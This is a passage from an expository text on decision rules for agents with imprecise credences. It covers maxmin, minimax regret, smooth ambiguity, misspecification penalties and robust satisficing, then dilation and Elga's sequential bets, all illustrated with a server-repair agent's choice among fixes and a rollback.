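The rule reproduces Ellsberg's choices. If the chance of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the lowest expected payoffs are 1/3 for the bet on red, 0 for black, 1/3 for red or yellow, and 2/3 for black or yellow. The agent therefore prefers the bet on red in the first pair and the bet on black or yellow in the second. This violates the sure-thing principle because the worst case depends on the bet. It is an urn with no black balls for the bet on black, and an urn with no yellow balls for the bet on red or yellow.

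In return, the agent is guaranteed an expected utility of at least the score, whichever probability function in the set is right. Troffaes describes this as the best an agent can do against an opponent who picks the probability function to hurt it, which is a good reason to use maxmin against a hacker. A disk failure involves no such opponent, and there the guarantee can mean giving up a lot of expected utility. In the coin example, the maxmin rule picks the sure 2.35 over bet 3, whose expected utility is between 2.28 and 2.70. The agent passes up a possible gain of 0.35 to avoid doing worse by 0.07.

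The Hurwicz rule puts a weight w on the worst case and the rest on the best case:

H(a) = w · min Eₚ(a) + (1 − w) · max Eₚ(a)

A fix scores 30w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 40w, which is more than the rollback's 45 when w is below 0.625. The rule favours the known chances in Ellsberg's urn when w is above 0.5. An agent with a w of 0.6 would therefore avoid the unknown bets in the urn but still apply a fix to the server. Like maxmin, the rule violates the sure-thing principle. The evidence doesn't determine w, which the designer sets to express a degree of caution.

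If the agent has a best guess as well as a range, it can take a weighted average of the expected utility under that guess and the expected utility in the worst case. If the best guess is 0.6 and has weight r, fix 1 scores 60r + 30(1 − r), which beats the rollback when r is above 0.5. This rule suits an agent with a reasonable estimate that it doesn't fully trust, and it is close to how Ellsberg thought people choose.

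### Regret and the other options on the menu

The agent can also ask how much it might lose by not choosing the best available act. For each p in the set, regret is the gap between the expected utility of the best act under p and that of the act chosen. The minimax regret rule chooses the act with the lowest value of

max [ max Eₚ(b) − Eₚ(a) ]

where the outer maximum runs over all p in K and the inner one over all available acts b. At a credence of 0.3, fix 2 is worth 70 and fix 1 only 30, so fix 1 has a worst-case regret of 40. The same holds for fix 2 at a credence of 0.7. The rollback's worst-case regret is 70 − 45 = 25, and leaving the server alone has 45. The agent rolls back.

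But suppose fix 2 isn't available. Fix 1's worst-case regret falls to 15, because the best alternative at a credence of 0.3 is the rollback, worth 45. The rollback's worst-case regret is still 25, because fix 1 is worth 70 at the other end of the credence range. So the agent applies fix 1. If someone then adds fix 2 to the menu, the agent switches to the rollback, even though it doesn't choose fix 2.

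The rule's ranking of two acts can depend on which other acts are available, which violates part of Savage's ordering postulate. The rule still satisfies the sure-thing principle, because a payoff that all the acts share cancels out in the subtraction. For the same reason, it ranks the two acts in each of Ellsberg's pairs equally.

### Weighting the members of the set

All the rules so far either ignore the probability functions between the extremes or give them no particular weight. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed the weighted alternative that avoids Savage's collapse to a single prior. The agent puts a weight μ(p) on each probability function and scores an act by

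V(a) = Σₚ μ(p) · φ(Eₚ(a))

where φ is an increasing function. A straight-line φ gives ordinary SEU, and a concave one, which flattens out as utility rises, makes the agent cautious. To compare a fix with the rollback, one can find the sure utility that would have the same score:

| Attitude φ(x) | Half the weight on 0.3, half on 0.7 | Weight spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 50 |
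| ln x | 45.8 | 48.6 |
| −1/x | 42.0 | 47.2 |

When the weight is on the two ends, the logarithmic agent applies a fix and the −1/x agent rolls back. Both apply a fix when the weight is spread evenly.

Klibanoff and colleagues think that many people who worry about not knowing the right probabilities would, on reflection, find it justified to violate the sure-thing principle. Their theory lets an agent violate it only when the agent has that kind of doubt. It also separates the agent's beliefs (μ) from its caution (φ). The maxmin rule doesn't separate them, so a wider set could mean that the agent knows less or that its designer is more cautious. With the smooth rule, a designer can give two agents the same evidence and make one more cautious.

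If φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α and each end of the range gets half the weight, a fix is worth 36.7 when α is 0.1 and 30.7 when α is 1. As α grows, the value falls towards 30, which is its value under maxmin.

The difficulty with μ is that the server agent has no grounds for exact weights, and the table shows that the weights can change the choice. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) studies a special case in which the agent believes that enough data would reveal the true probability function, so the weights have a clear subject. The server agent is in a similar position, since the machine's purchase record would show which supplier made it. Its weights on the suppliers are then ordinary credences about a checkable fact, though they may still be badly supported.

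All these rules first evaluate an act under each probability function and then combine the results. *Aggregate then evaluate* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) reverses the order. In its version of Ellsberg's urn, 60 balls are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Instead of evaluating a bet on blue 61 times, once for each possible mix, the agent gives blue a single decision weight, such as 0.25, and yellow another, such as 0.28. The weights add up to less than 2/3, the known probability of drawing blue or yellow, because the agent is wary of the unknown proportion. A bet that pays $6 on blue is then worth 0.25 × 6 = $1.50 to someone who cares only about average winnings. Schmeidler's Choquet rule is an example of this approach, which saves computation when there are many models but requires someone to set the weights.

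### Penalising distance from a model

None of this helps if the right probability function lies outside the set. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent start with a single reference model q and assume that it is only an approximation. They let the agent consider every other probability function too, but with a penalty that grows with its distance from q:

V(a) = min [ Eₚ(a) + λ · D(p‖q) ]

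Here the minimum runs over all probability functions p, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and λ sets the price of each nat of divergence. The smaller λ is, the less the agent trusts its reference model. The minimum has a simple form:

V(a) = −λ ln Σₛ q(s) · e^(−u(a, s)/λ)

Suppose the reference credence in model 1 is 0.5 and λ is 100. An imaginary opponent who wants fix 1 to fail can lower the credence, but incurs a larger penalty the further it moves from 0.5. The opponent stops at about 0.27. The fix then has an expected utility of 26.9, and the penalty adds 11.1, for a total of 38.0, so the agent rolls back. If λ is 1,000, the penalty grows so quickly that the opponent stops at 0.475. The total is then 48.8, and the agent applies the fix. The choice changes at a λ of about 250.

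With one reference model, the formula ranks acts exactly as an SEU agent would if it had a credence of 0.5 and replaced each utility u with −e^(−u/λ). The rule therefore keeps the sure-thing principle, and an observer could not tell from the agent's choices among the four repairs whether it distrusts its model or just dislikes risk. However, the rule violates independence, which requires that mixing two acts with the same third act, at known probabilities, should not change the preference between them. For example, the agent values each fix at 38 but a coin toss between them at 50.

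Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend the rule to an agent with several candidate models. They call these structured models, because the agent has substantive reasons for each of them. All other probability functions are unstructured, and the agent considers them only as protection against error. The score is

V(a) = min [ Eₚ(a) + λ · min D(p‖q) ]

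where the inner minimum runs over the structured models q, so an unstructured function costs less the closer it is to any of them. If the structured models are all the credences from 0.3 to 0.7, a fix is worth 21.0 when λ is 100 and 29.0 when λ is 1,000. As λ grows without limit, the value rises to 30, which is the maxmin score. The maxmin rule is therefore the special case for an agent that is cautious about which of its models is right but doesn't worry that all of them may be wrong. With a single structured model, the formula reduces to Hansen and Sargent's.

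To justify the formula, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the agent two preference relations. Its mental preference ranks one act above another only if the first has a higher penalised score under every structured model, so it is usually incomplete. Its behavioural preference is complete, because the agent has to do something. A principle of caution connects them: the agent takes a sure option unless its mental preference favours the uncertain one. With λ at 100, fix 1 scores 58.4 under the model at 0.7 but only 21.0 under the model at 0.3. The agent therefore can't rank fix 1 against the sure 45 from rolling back, so it rolls back.

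They also prove that if the mental preference satisfied independence, the agent would trust its models completely and follow maxmin. Representing an agent that worries about misspecification therefore requires an axiom weaker than independence.

A less extreme version drops the principle of caution. The agent calculates the penalised score for each structured model and combines the scores with weights and a concave φ, as in the smooth rule. With a logarithmic φ and half the weight on each end, a fix was worth 45.8. A λ of 1,000 reduces this to 44.7, just enough to make the agent roll back. An agent that thinks all its models are wrong can't treat a weight as its credence that a model is right, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret each weight as the credence that a model is the best approximation on the list.

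This rule treats misspecification more carefully than the others, but it protects against only some kinds of error. The penalty is infinite for any probability function that gives positive probability to an event with zero probability under a structured model, so the agent ignores that function unless another structured model also gives the event positive probability. If the server's power supply is failing and every structured model gives that a probability of zero, the agent will ignore the failure at any value of λ and still value the rollback at 45, however wrong that is. The rule corrects for wrong probabilities only over the listed states, so someone still has to make sure the list includes the right ones.

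### Good enough on most of the set

People who plan for climate change or water shortages often use a different standard, robust satisficing, under which the agent looks for an act that does well enough across a wide range of possibilities instead of the best act on one estimate. Robust satisficing, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine in *Tough enough?*, comes from Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND.

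In one application, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and a combination of the two. They simulated an economy under 1,611 combinations of plausible parameter values, identified the five parameters that mattered most, and measured each policy's regret in every scenario. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technologies became cheaper with scale or people could learn about them by adopting them.

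Mogensen and Thorstad's version for credal sets sets a threshold t and counts how much of the set makes an act good enough:

R(a) = share of K on which Eₚ(a) ≥ t

At a threshold of 40, the rollback is good enough at every credence, while Fix 1 is good enough only from 0.4 to 0.7, three quarters of the range, so the agent rolls back. At a threshold of 50, the rollback is never good enough and each fix is good enough on half the range, so the agent applies a fix. At a threshold of 20, every act is good enough at every credence, including leaving the server alone, even though the rollback is better under both models. To avoid this, Mogensen and Thorstad treat the threshold as a necessary condition and rule out dominated acts separately.

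A standard that accepts an act for being good enough on "three quarters" of the credal range may rely on the exact probabilities it was meant to avoid. It requires a measure of the range, and such a measure looks like a probability over probabilities. If the measure is one, the agent can average it into a single credence, as Savage pointed out. It also isn't obvious which measure to use. If we weight credences evenly, each fix passes the threshold of 40 on 75 per cent of the range. If we instead weight the odds of model 1 against model 2 evenly, fix 1 passes on 87.5 per cent and fix 2 on about 56 per cent.

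A defender can reply that the members of a credal set together describe a single imprecise state of mind. They aren't rival claims of which exactly one is true, so the measure isn't a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this is, partly because planners often say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that one of them is correct. The reply also works badly for the server, because its range comes from two suppliers' repair records and exactly one of those suppliers made the machine. If planners count possible futures instead of probability functions, the reply fails, since exactly one future will happen.

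The other challenge is to explain why the agent should choose an act that is merely good enough, rather than the one that is best on the largest share of the credal set, as Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Herbert Simon's argument for satisficing doesn't answer this, because it concerns when to stop searching for more options, and here the agent already has its options.

Mogensen and Thorstad answer with a comparison to voting. Starr's rule counts each probability function as one vote for the act it ranks highest. Suppose a policy combining a tax with a subsidy gets 60 per cent of the votes and the tax alone gets 40 per cent. If someone splits the combined policy into two versions with slightly different subsidies, each may get 30 per cent, and the tax alone wins. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable option, so the two versions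 needn't take votes from each other.

This argument requires a fixed threshold. Lempert and colleagues usually define "good enough" as low regret, which depends on the other options and so reintroduces the problem. They like regret because planners want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed threshold suits catastrophes better, since a disaster is just as bad if nothing could have prevented it. They also concede that another voting method, with no threshold, might be better still. A threshold makes obvious sense for a server with a contractual minimum level of service, but for an agent with no such minimum, the designer would have to invent a threshold, and in this example the threshold determines the answer.

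### Do permissive rules permit nearly everything?

Mogensen and Thorstad expect that both E-admissibility and maximality would permit all three climate policies, because for each policy the evidence allows a probability function that favours it. They object that a single function in the set can then make a policy permissible even if all the others favour a different one.

The server agent would face a dangerous version of this if it could also install an experimental patch worth 180 under model 1 and −120 under model 2. At a credence of 0.7 in model 1, the patch has an expected utility of 90, more than any other act, so E-admissibility permits it. At 0.3, its expected utility is −30. An agent that chose at random among the permitted acts would sometimes install it.

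The rules still exclude some acts, and they exclude more as the evidence improves. In the original example, if the lower end of the range rises above 0.45, maximality excludes the rollback. If it rises above 0.5, both rules permit only fix 1. A defender can say that the rules permitted more acts earlier only because the evidence was weaker.

E-admissibility can permit many acts, and the agent still has to choose one. If there are 20 possible faults, each with its own fix, and each fault is the most likely one under some probability function in the set, E-admissibility could permit all 20 fixes.

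One answer to the objection is to apply maxmin to the E-admissible acts. This removes the experimental patch, whose lowest expected utility is −30, and leaves the two fixes, whose lowest is 30 each. The agent can also treat a long list of permitted acts as a reason to get more information. Looking up the supplier would narrow the server agent's range to 0.3 or 0.7, and either value would settle the choice. If the agent can't look it up, it can ask an engineer. The objection therefore succeeds against a permissive rule used as the software's only instruction, but is much weaker if the rule only filters the acts and a tie-breaker or a person chooses among those left.

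### Do worst-case rules make every act look terrible?

The opposite complaint is that once the credal set is wide enough to reflect the agent's actual uncertainty, every act has a terrible worst case, and the agent picks the least terrible one. Suppose the engineers add a third model, in which the disk is failing. In this model, any repair, including the rollback, destroys customer data and is worth −1,000, while leaving the server alone is worth −900. The engineers can't rule out any credence up to 0.5 in the third model. Model 1 still has between 30 and 70 per cent of the remaining credence.

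| Act | Lowest expected utility | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Apply either fix | −485 | 47.5 |
| Roll back | −477.5 | 40 |
| Leave the server alone | −437.5 | 45 |

The maxmin agent leaves the server broken because the third model slightly favours doing nothing, and the maxmin rule gives that model as much weight as the set allows. The terrible scores under that model don't cause this alone. If all four acts were worth −1,000 under it, the scores would be just as bad, but the rollback would rank first.

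Minimax regret does better here because most of the loss is common to all the acts and cancels out. The agent still chooses the rollback. The encyclopedia describes another remedy, in which the agent uses Gärdenfors and Sahlin's index of reliability to drop the probability functions that fall below a threshold, then applies maxmin to the rest. If that removes every function with a credence above 0.1 in the third model, the lowest expected utilities become −59.5 for the rollback, −67.5 for doing nothing and −73 for either fix, so the agent again chooses the rollback.

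Formenti points out that maxmin treats every probability function in the set equally and ignores every function outside it. The economists Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini instead add a penalty to each function, so that functions count for less the more far-fetched they are. Hansen and Sargent's rule is a special case of this approach.

Each remedy requires the designer to decide which worst cases deserve attention. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, accept that if an agent allows for too many ways in which its models could be wrong, little of value can be said about what it should do. But an SEU agent also faces this issue. If it has a credence above about 0.26 in the failing disk and splits the rest 60 to 40 in favour of model 1, it prefers leaving the server alone to applying fix 1, which is sometimes the right decision. The objection is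 strongest when a model with almost no evidence for it determines the choice, and weakest when the harm is irreversible and the engineers have good reason to fear it.

### The rules on the server

These results are for the original four acts, without a coin toss.

| Rule | Choice on the server | What it gives up | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either fix or the rollback | Completeness | Leaves too many acts, including some that are never best |
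| E-admissibility | Either fix | Completeness | Permits an act that is best on one probability function and disastrous on others |
| Interval dominance | Either fix or the rollback | Completeness | Permits paying a pointless fee |
| Maxmin | Rollback, 45 to 30 | Sure-thing principle | One extreme probability function decides |
| Hurwicz | A fix if the weight on the worst case is below 0.625 | Sure-thing principle | Ignores everything between the extremes |
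| Best guess and worst case | Fix 1 if the weight on a guess of 0.6 is above 0.5 | Sure-thing principle | Nothing in the evidence sets the weight |
| Minimax regret | Rollback, with a regret of 25 to 40 | One ranking for all menus | An option the agent rejects can change its choice |
| Smooth ambiguity, half weight on each end | A fix with ln x (45.8), the rollback with −1/x (42.0) | Sure-thing principle | Needs exact weights on the set |
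| Hansen and Sargent's penalty, reference credence 0.5 | Rollback at λ = 100 (38.0), a fix at λ = 1,000 (48.8) | Independence | Can't allow for a fault the reference model considers impossible |
| Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' penalty, credences 0.3 to 0.7 | Rollback at λ = 100 (21.0) and λ = 1,000 (29.0) | Sure-thing principle | Adds more caution to maxmin and still misses unlisted faults |
| Robust satisficing | Rollback for thresholds above 30 and up to 45, a fix from there up to 70 | Sure-thing principle | The threshold and the way of measuring the set decide |

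## Updating imprecise beliefs and choosing in sequence

Most repair jobs require more than one choice. The agent runs a test, reads the result, tries something and decides what to do next. An SEU agent that updates by Bayes' rule can make these choices one at a time, because after each result it still prefers the act called for by the plan that looked best at the start. This property is called dynamic consistency, and an agent with a credal set can lack it.

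### Updating each member of the set

The standard way to update a credal set K is to apply Bayes' rule to every member separately. After learning E, the agent's credences in H are

K(H | E) = { p(H | E) : p in K and p(E) > 0 }

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, regard this as the most natural extension of ordinary updating. New information often narrows the range of probabilities, as one would hope. With the bent coins, three heads in a row narrowed the range from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.76–0.80. But new information can also widen a range, leave it unchanged, or reverse the agent's preferences.

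Widening is known as dilation. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a proposition X, so its credence in X runs from 0 to 1. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and truthfully reports whether it "matches" X, meaning that it landed heads and X is true, or tails and X is false. If a member of the set gives X a credence of x, then

p(heads | match) = 0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x

The agent's credence in heads was exactly 0.5, and after the report it ranges from 0 to 1. A report of "no match" has the same effect, because each member's credence in heads then becomes 1 − x. So the agent knows in advance that either report will make its precise credence imprecise.

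This looks absurd, but it's hard to say which step is wrong. After a report of a match, heads and X are either both true or both false, so an agent with no view on X can't keep a firm 0.5 for heads. A designer can't avoid the problem by choosing a different set of probabilities, either. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that a set that allows fair coins and is immune to dilation can't have any real imprecision. The example suggests why, since a fair coin can be paired with any proposition that has an imprecise credence. Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, defends a theory of imprecise probability built on avoiding sure losses, and finds that dilation is the only one of a list of known updating anomalies that the theory doesn't avoid.

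The opposite problem is inertia, where evidence fails to narrow the agent's range of beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, and a designer who wants to assume nothing gives the agent every prior probability strictly between 0 and 1 that it is the 80 per cent coin. Ten heads in a row multiply the odds in favour of that coin by 4¹⁰, or about a million. But a prior that started at odds of one in a trillion has then reached only about one in a million, and the set includes others that started lower still. After any number of heads, the agent's probabilities still cover everything between 0 and 1.

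The designer can fix this by excluding extreme priors at the start. If the priors run from 0.01 to 0.99, ten heads raise the bottom of the range to 0.9999. The likelihood cut-off described earlier also works. It keeps only the priors that made the ten heads at least a tenth as probable as the prior that fit them best, which removes everything below about 0.1. Both methods require an assumption that doesn't come from the evidence.

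Reversal affects the choice itself. In Ellsberg's urn, where a third of the balls are red, a maxmin agent prefers a ticket on black or yellow, whose lowest chance of winning is 2/3, to one on red or yellow, whose lowest chance is 1/3. Now someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. If b is the earlier chance of black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3, then

p(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b)

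After the announcement "not yellow", the chance of red runs from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black runs from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance of winning is now 1/3 for the ticket on red or yellow and 0 for the ticket on black or yellow, so the agent wants to swap the second ticket for the first. If the announcement had been "yellow", both tickets would have won and the agent wouldn't have cared which it held.

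A trader can exploit this. The agent starts with the ticket on red or yellow and pays 0.1 to swap it for the other. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent pays another 0.1 to swap back. It ends up 0.1 or 0.2 poorer than if it had kept its original ticket, whatever the ball's colour.

An agent that sees this coming won't pay the opening fee, but it will pay up to 1/3 to make the later swap impossible. If the swap is available, the agent knows it will end up with the equivalent of the ticket on red or yellow, which is worth 1/3 at worst. Without the swap, it would have the other ticket, which is worth 2/3. Bradley and Steele illustrate this kind of planning with Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows what he will do when he hears the sirens.

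### Paying not to know

Information that costs nothing and doesn't alter the outcomes can't hurt an SEU agent, on average, by its own lights. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. In symbols,

Σₑ p(e) · maxₐ E(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ p(e) · E(a | e)

where e is what the agent might learn and a is an act. On the left, the agent learns e and then picks the best act for it. On the right, it has to pick one act to cover every e. The left side can't be smaller, since the agent could always learn e and then do what it would have done anyway.

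Bradley and Steele give an example in which a maxmin agent would pay to avoid information. A fair coin selects one of two urns, and someone draws a marble from that urn. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The agent knows that each urn holds ten marbles and that ten of the twenty are black, but not how the black marbles are divided between the urns. Its credence in black is 0.5, so the bet has an expected value of 1 and the agent accepts. If it first learns which urn the coin selected, its credence in black becomes the whole range from 0 to 1. The bet's lowest expected value is then −1, so the agent declines and gets 0. It would decline after learning that either urn was selected, so it will pay any fee below 1 to avoid being told.

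The server agent could do the same. Suppose that, based on good records, its credence in model 1 is exactly 0.5, and that fix 2 isn't available. Fix 1 has an expected utility of 50 and the rollback 45. The server also has a diagnostic lamp that turns green under one model and red under the other, but nobody knows which colour goes with which model. After the agent sees the lamp, its credence in model 1 ranges from 0 to 1, so the lowest expected utility of fix 1 is 0 and the agent rolls back. It would therefore give up as much as 5 units of utility to keep the lamp covered. A technician would look at the lamp, find the colour uninformative and carry on with fix 1.

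A maxmin agent welcomes other information as much as any other agent does. In the original case, with both fixes available and a range of 0.3 to 0.7, learning who supplied the machine settles the credence at 0.3 or 0.7. One of the fixes is then worth 70, compared with 45 for the rollback, so finding out is worth up to 25 to the agent.

Bradley and Steele compare the credal set to a committee to explain why its members can all oppose looking, even though Good's theorem applies to each of them. A member certain that all the black marbles are in urn X would, if deciding alone, bet on urn X and decline on urn Y, and so would expect to make 1.5 after learning the urn, compared with 1 without learning it. A member certain of the reverse would make the opposite choices and expect the same gain of 0.5. But the decision belongs to the committee, and both members know it will decline whichever urn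 it is, so they vote against finding out.

Maxmin is not the only rule with this problem. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. If it learns the result of the toss before choosing between A and B, it will pick A, so it faces a toss between A and C. If it commits to B first, it gets the toss between B and C, which it prefers, so it will pay money to commit before it learns the result. Any rule that violates independence strongly enough to reverse a preference like this will sometimes make an agent pay to avoid information.

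Bradley and Steele conclude that it's better to give up completeness. They prove that maximality always permits an agent to accept free information, which is an advantage over maxmin. But maximality sometimes also permits paying to avoid free information, so a program that picks among permitted acts at random will sometimes do so.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise credences at all. The case needs no new information. The agent receives two offers in quick succession, knows that both are coming, doesn't change its mind about H in between, and cares only about money. Elga used a range of 0.1 to 0.8. With 0.3 to 0.7, the figures are:

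| | H true | H false | Expected gain at 0.3 | Expected gain at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with an exact credence accepts bet A if the credence is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. E-admissibility and maximality permit an agent with the range of credences to refuse both bets and gain nothing, even though accepting both would guarantee a gain of 5. Levi accepted this result because he thought the agent need not use the same probability function for both choices. Elga finds it absurd but admits he has no further argument for that view.

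Elga then considers how a defender of imprecise credences might fix the view. The agent could bet as if its credence were the midpoint of its range, here 0.5, and it would then accept both bets. But if the evidence is too thin to justify an exact credence, it's odd that the same evidence would justify exact betting odds.

The agent's range of credences could instead narrow to fit its choices. If it refuses bet A, its credence in H narrows to between 0.6 and 0.7, and it then accepts bet B. Elga objects that this changes the agent's beliefs without any evidence. On this view, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

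The agent could instead leave its beliefs alone and form a plan, so that refusing bet A commits it to accepting bet B. Or one could say that each refusal is rational and only the sequence of two refusals is irrational. Elga answers both proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Suppose she is considering bet B, either after refusing bet A or without ever having heard of A. Her beliefs and the money at stake are the same in both situations, so rationality can't require her to accept B in one and let her refuse it in the other. Elga also finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

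*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) withdraws one claim and strengthens another. Elga had written that maxmin can let an agent refuse both bets. Teddy Seidenfeld, and later Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that an agent with foresight won't. If it has accepted bet A, adding bet B gives it 5 for certain, while stopping there risks −2.5, so it accepts bet B. If it has refused bet A, bet B risks −2.5 against a certain 0, so it refuses bet B. An agent that foresees this is choosing between 5 and 0 at the start, so it accepts both bets. Elga conceded the point but added that maxmin sometimes requires paying to avoid information, which is the problem in the lamp example.

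The midpoint rule is worse than Elga said, because its bets may not match those of any agent with exact credences. For example, suppose there are three possible faults and the set contains every way of dividing the probability among them. Each fault's midpoint is 0.5, so the midpoints add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

Elga's conclusion is about perfect rationality. In a footnote to the original paper, Elga allows that theories such as maxmin may instead describe how a less than ideal agent should act on its imprecise credences, and says that the argument does not count against them on that reading. Every agent we can build is less than ideal, so a designer can use the two bets as a test the software should pass without accepting that its credences must be exact.

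### What the replies give up

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. They hold that a theory fails if it requires an agent to take a sure loss, but not if it only permits one. This is defensible as a claim about rationality but incomplete as a specification, because an agent that tosses a coin whenever its rule permits two acts will refuse both bets a quarter of the time.

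Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defends maxmin. He proves that a maxmin agent will accept at least one of the bets if it knows its own credal set, remembers what it chose, and is certain that it will choose rationally later and that its beliefs about H won't change. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance don't guarantee this even under the same conditions. Chandler also points out that the agent decides on bet A and then on bet B, and never chooses directly between "both" and "neither". He sees no reason why rationality should require the power to bind oneself in advance. His defence still has the drawback Elga named, which is that a maxmin agent with foresight covers the lamp.

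Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, disputes the assumption that agents can foresee their own choices. Suppose a ticket costs 45 cents and pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on some distant New Year's Day. Most people would waver, and might buy it on one occasion and refuse it on another without any change in their evidence. Mahtani thinks this instability is typical of imprecise credences. But someone who can't predict what they will do about bet B can't reason backwards from it to bet A. Of the repairs Elga rejected, Mahtani thinks planning and judging whole sequences hold up best, though the case of Sally is still a problem for both. Elga's own view has a problem too, since it would count nearly everyone as irrational for betting unstably.

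This is a strong point about people, but it has less force for software. Mahtani notes that an agent could follow an arbitrary but fixed rule, such as always accepting when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A program can have such a rule, and can run its own code on the later choice to see what it will do. But being predictable isn't enough, because an agent that uses E-admissibility and always refuses when that rule permits either act will predict its refusals perfectly and still turn down both bets every time.

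Sud (2014), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, tries to keep E-admissibility's permissiveness while passing Elga's test. The agent considers only present and future choices. An act is safe if the whole sequence will be best under some member of the set whatever the agent does later, and the agent must choose a safe act over an unsafe one. Accepting bet A is safe because the sequence then meets this standard whether or not the agent accepts bet B. Refusing bet A isn't safe, so the agent must accept it. Sud proves that the rule works for any finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single proposition.

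With three options at each step, it can fail. Sud's contestant opens door 1, 2 or 3, then door 4, 5 or 6, and collects what is behind both. Door 4 adds 4 if H is true and takes away 4 if it is false, door 5 does the reverse, and door 6 adds 2 either way. The totals, with H true and then H false, are:

| | Then door 4 | Then door 5 | Then door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 or 1 | 5 or 9 | 11 or 7 |
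| Door 2 | 9 or 6 | 1 or 14 | 7 or 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 or 3 | 4 or 11 | 10 or 9 |

The contestant's credence in H ranges from 0 to 1, so doors 4, 5 and 6 are each best at the second step under some credence in that range. But whether or not H is true, door 1 or door 3 followed by door 5 is worse than door 2 followed by door 6, and door 2 followed by door 4 is worse than door 1 followed by door 6. Every first choice can therefore lead to a pair that is worse than another available pair. If the credence ranged only from 0.3 to 0.7, the contestant would always pick door 6 at the second step and avoid these pairs, but reducing door 6's prize from 2 to 1 would bring the problem back.

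Maxmin with foresight handles the doors easily, choosing door 3 and then door 6 for at least 9. Sud's rule and two similar ones, by the philosophers Sarah Moss and Susanna Rinard, have another drawback, which Bradley (2019) shows in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* by offering Ellsberg's bets one after the other on two separate draws from the urn. All three rules pass Elga's test by requiring the whole sequence of choices to make sense under a single probability function. No single function fits both of Ellsberg's preferences, so none of the rules can endorse them. A function that gives black exactly 1/3 permits both choices because it is indifferent in both pairs, but a tiny bonus on black removes that indifference. This doesn't matter to a designer who thinks Ellsberg's choosers are mistaken, but it removes much of the reason for having a credal set if the designer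 adopted one to respect their caution.

### Making an agent's plans hold

A designer can have the agent choose, before it starts, a policy that specifies what to do after every possible observation, and then follow that policy. In the lamp example, one such policy is to apply fix 1 whatever the colour, which is worth 50. Looking at the lamp then does the agent no harm, so it has no reason to cover it. The agent also takes both of Elga's bets, and in the urn example it keeps its ticket on black or yellow after hearing "not yellow". Infra-Bayesianism builds this kind of commitment into its update rule.

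People find it hard to keep to a plan made yesterday because it can look foolish today, but a program runs the stored policy. Elga's comparison with breaking mirrors also has less force here, since the agent doesn't need its own reason to keep to the plan. The designer's reason is that the policy as a whole has the best worst case. Retraining the agent halfway through can still undo the commitment.

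The main difficulty is the number of possible policies. Ten yes-or-no tests have 1,024 possible sets of results, so with four repairs to choose from there are 4¹⁰²⁴ policies. An SEU agent can pick the best repair for each set of results separately, but a maxmin agent can't, because which probability function is worst depends on the entire policy. There are better methods for the maxmin agent than listing every policy, but they still can't divide the problem that way. The policy also doesn't specify what to do after an observation that nobody listed, such as the smell of a burning power supply.

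Backward induction avoids some of these problems because the agent chooses afresh at each step, taking into account what it will do later. Software is well suited to meeting Chandler's conditions because it can store its credal set, log its choices and simulate its later decisions. But the conditions fail if the agent restarts without its log, or if it can't predict its later choices because it samples its answers at random. Even when the conditions hold, a maxmin agent will pay to keep the lamp covered, so backward induction suits jobs in which the agent can't avoid the information.

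The designer can also restrict the agent to what economists call rectangular credal sets, under which step-by-step choices and overall plans agree. A rectangular set must allow every combination of what the agent might believe after one observation with what it might believe after another. In the lamp case's original set, the credences in model 1 after green and after red always average 0.5, so 0.9 after green goes with 0.1 after red. A rectangular set also allows a credence of 0 after both colours, which amounts to a credence of 0 before looking. Fix 1 then has a lowest expected utility of 0 from the start. The agent rolls back whether or not it sees the lamp, so it has no reason to cover the lamp.

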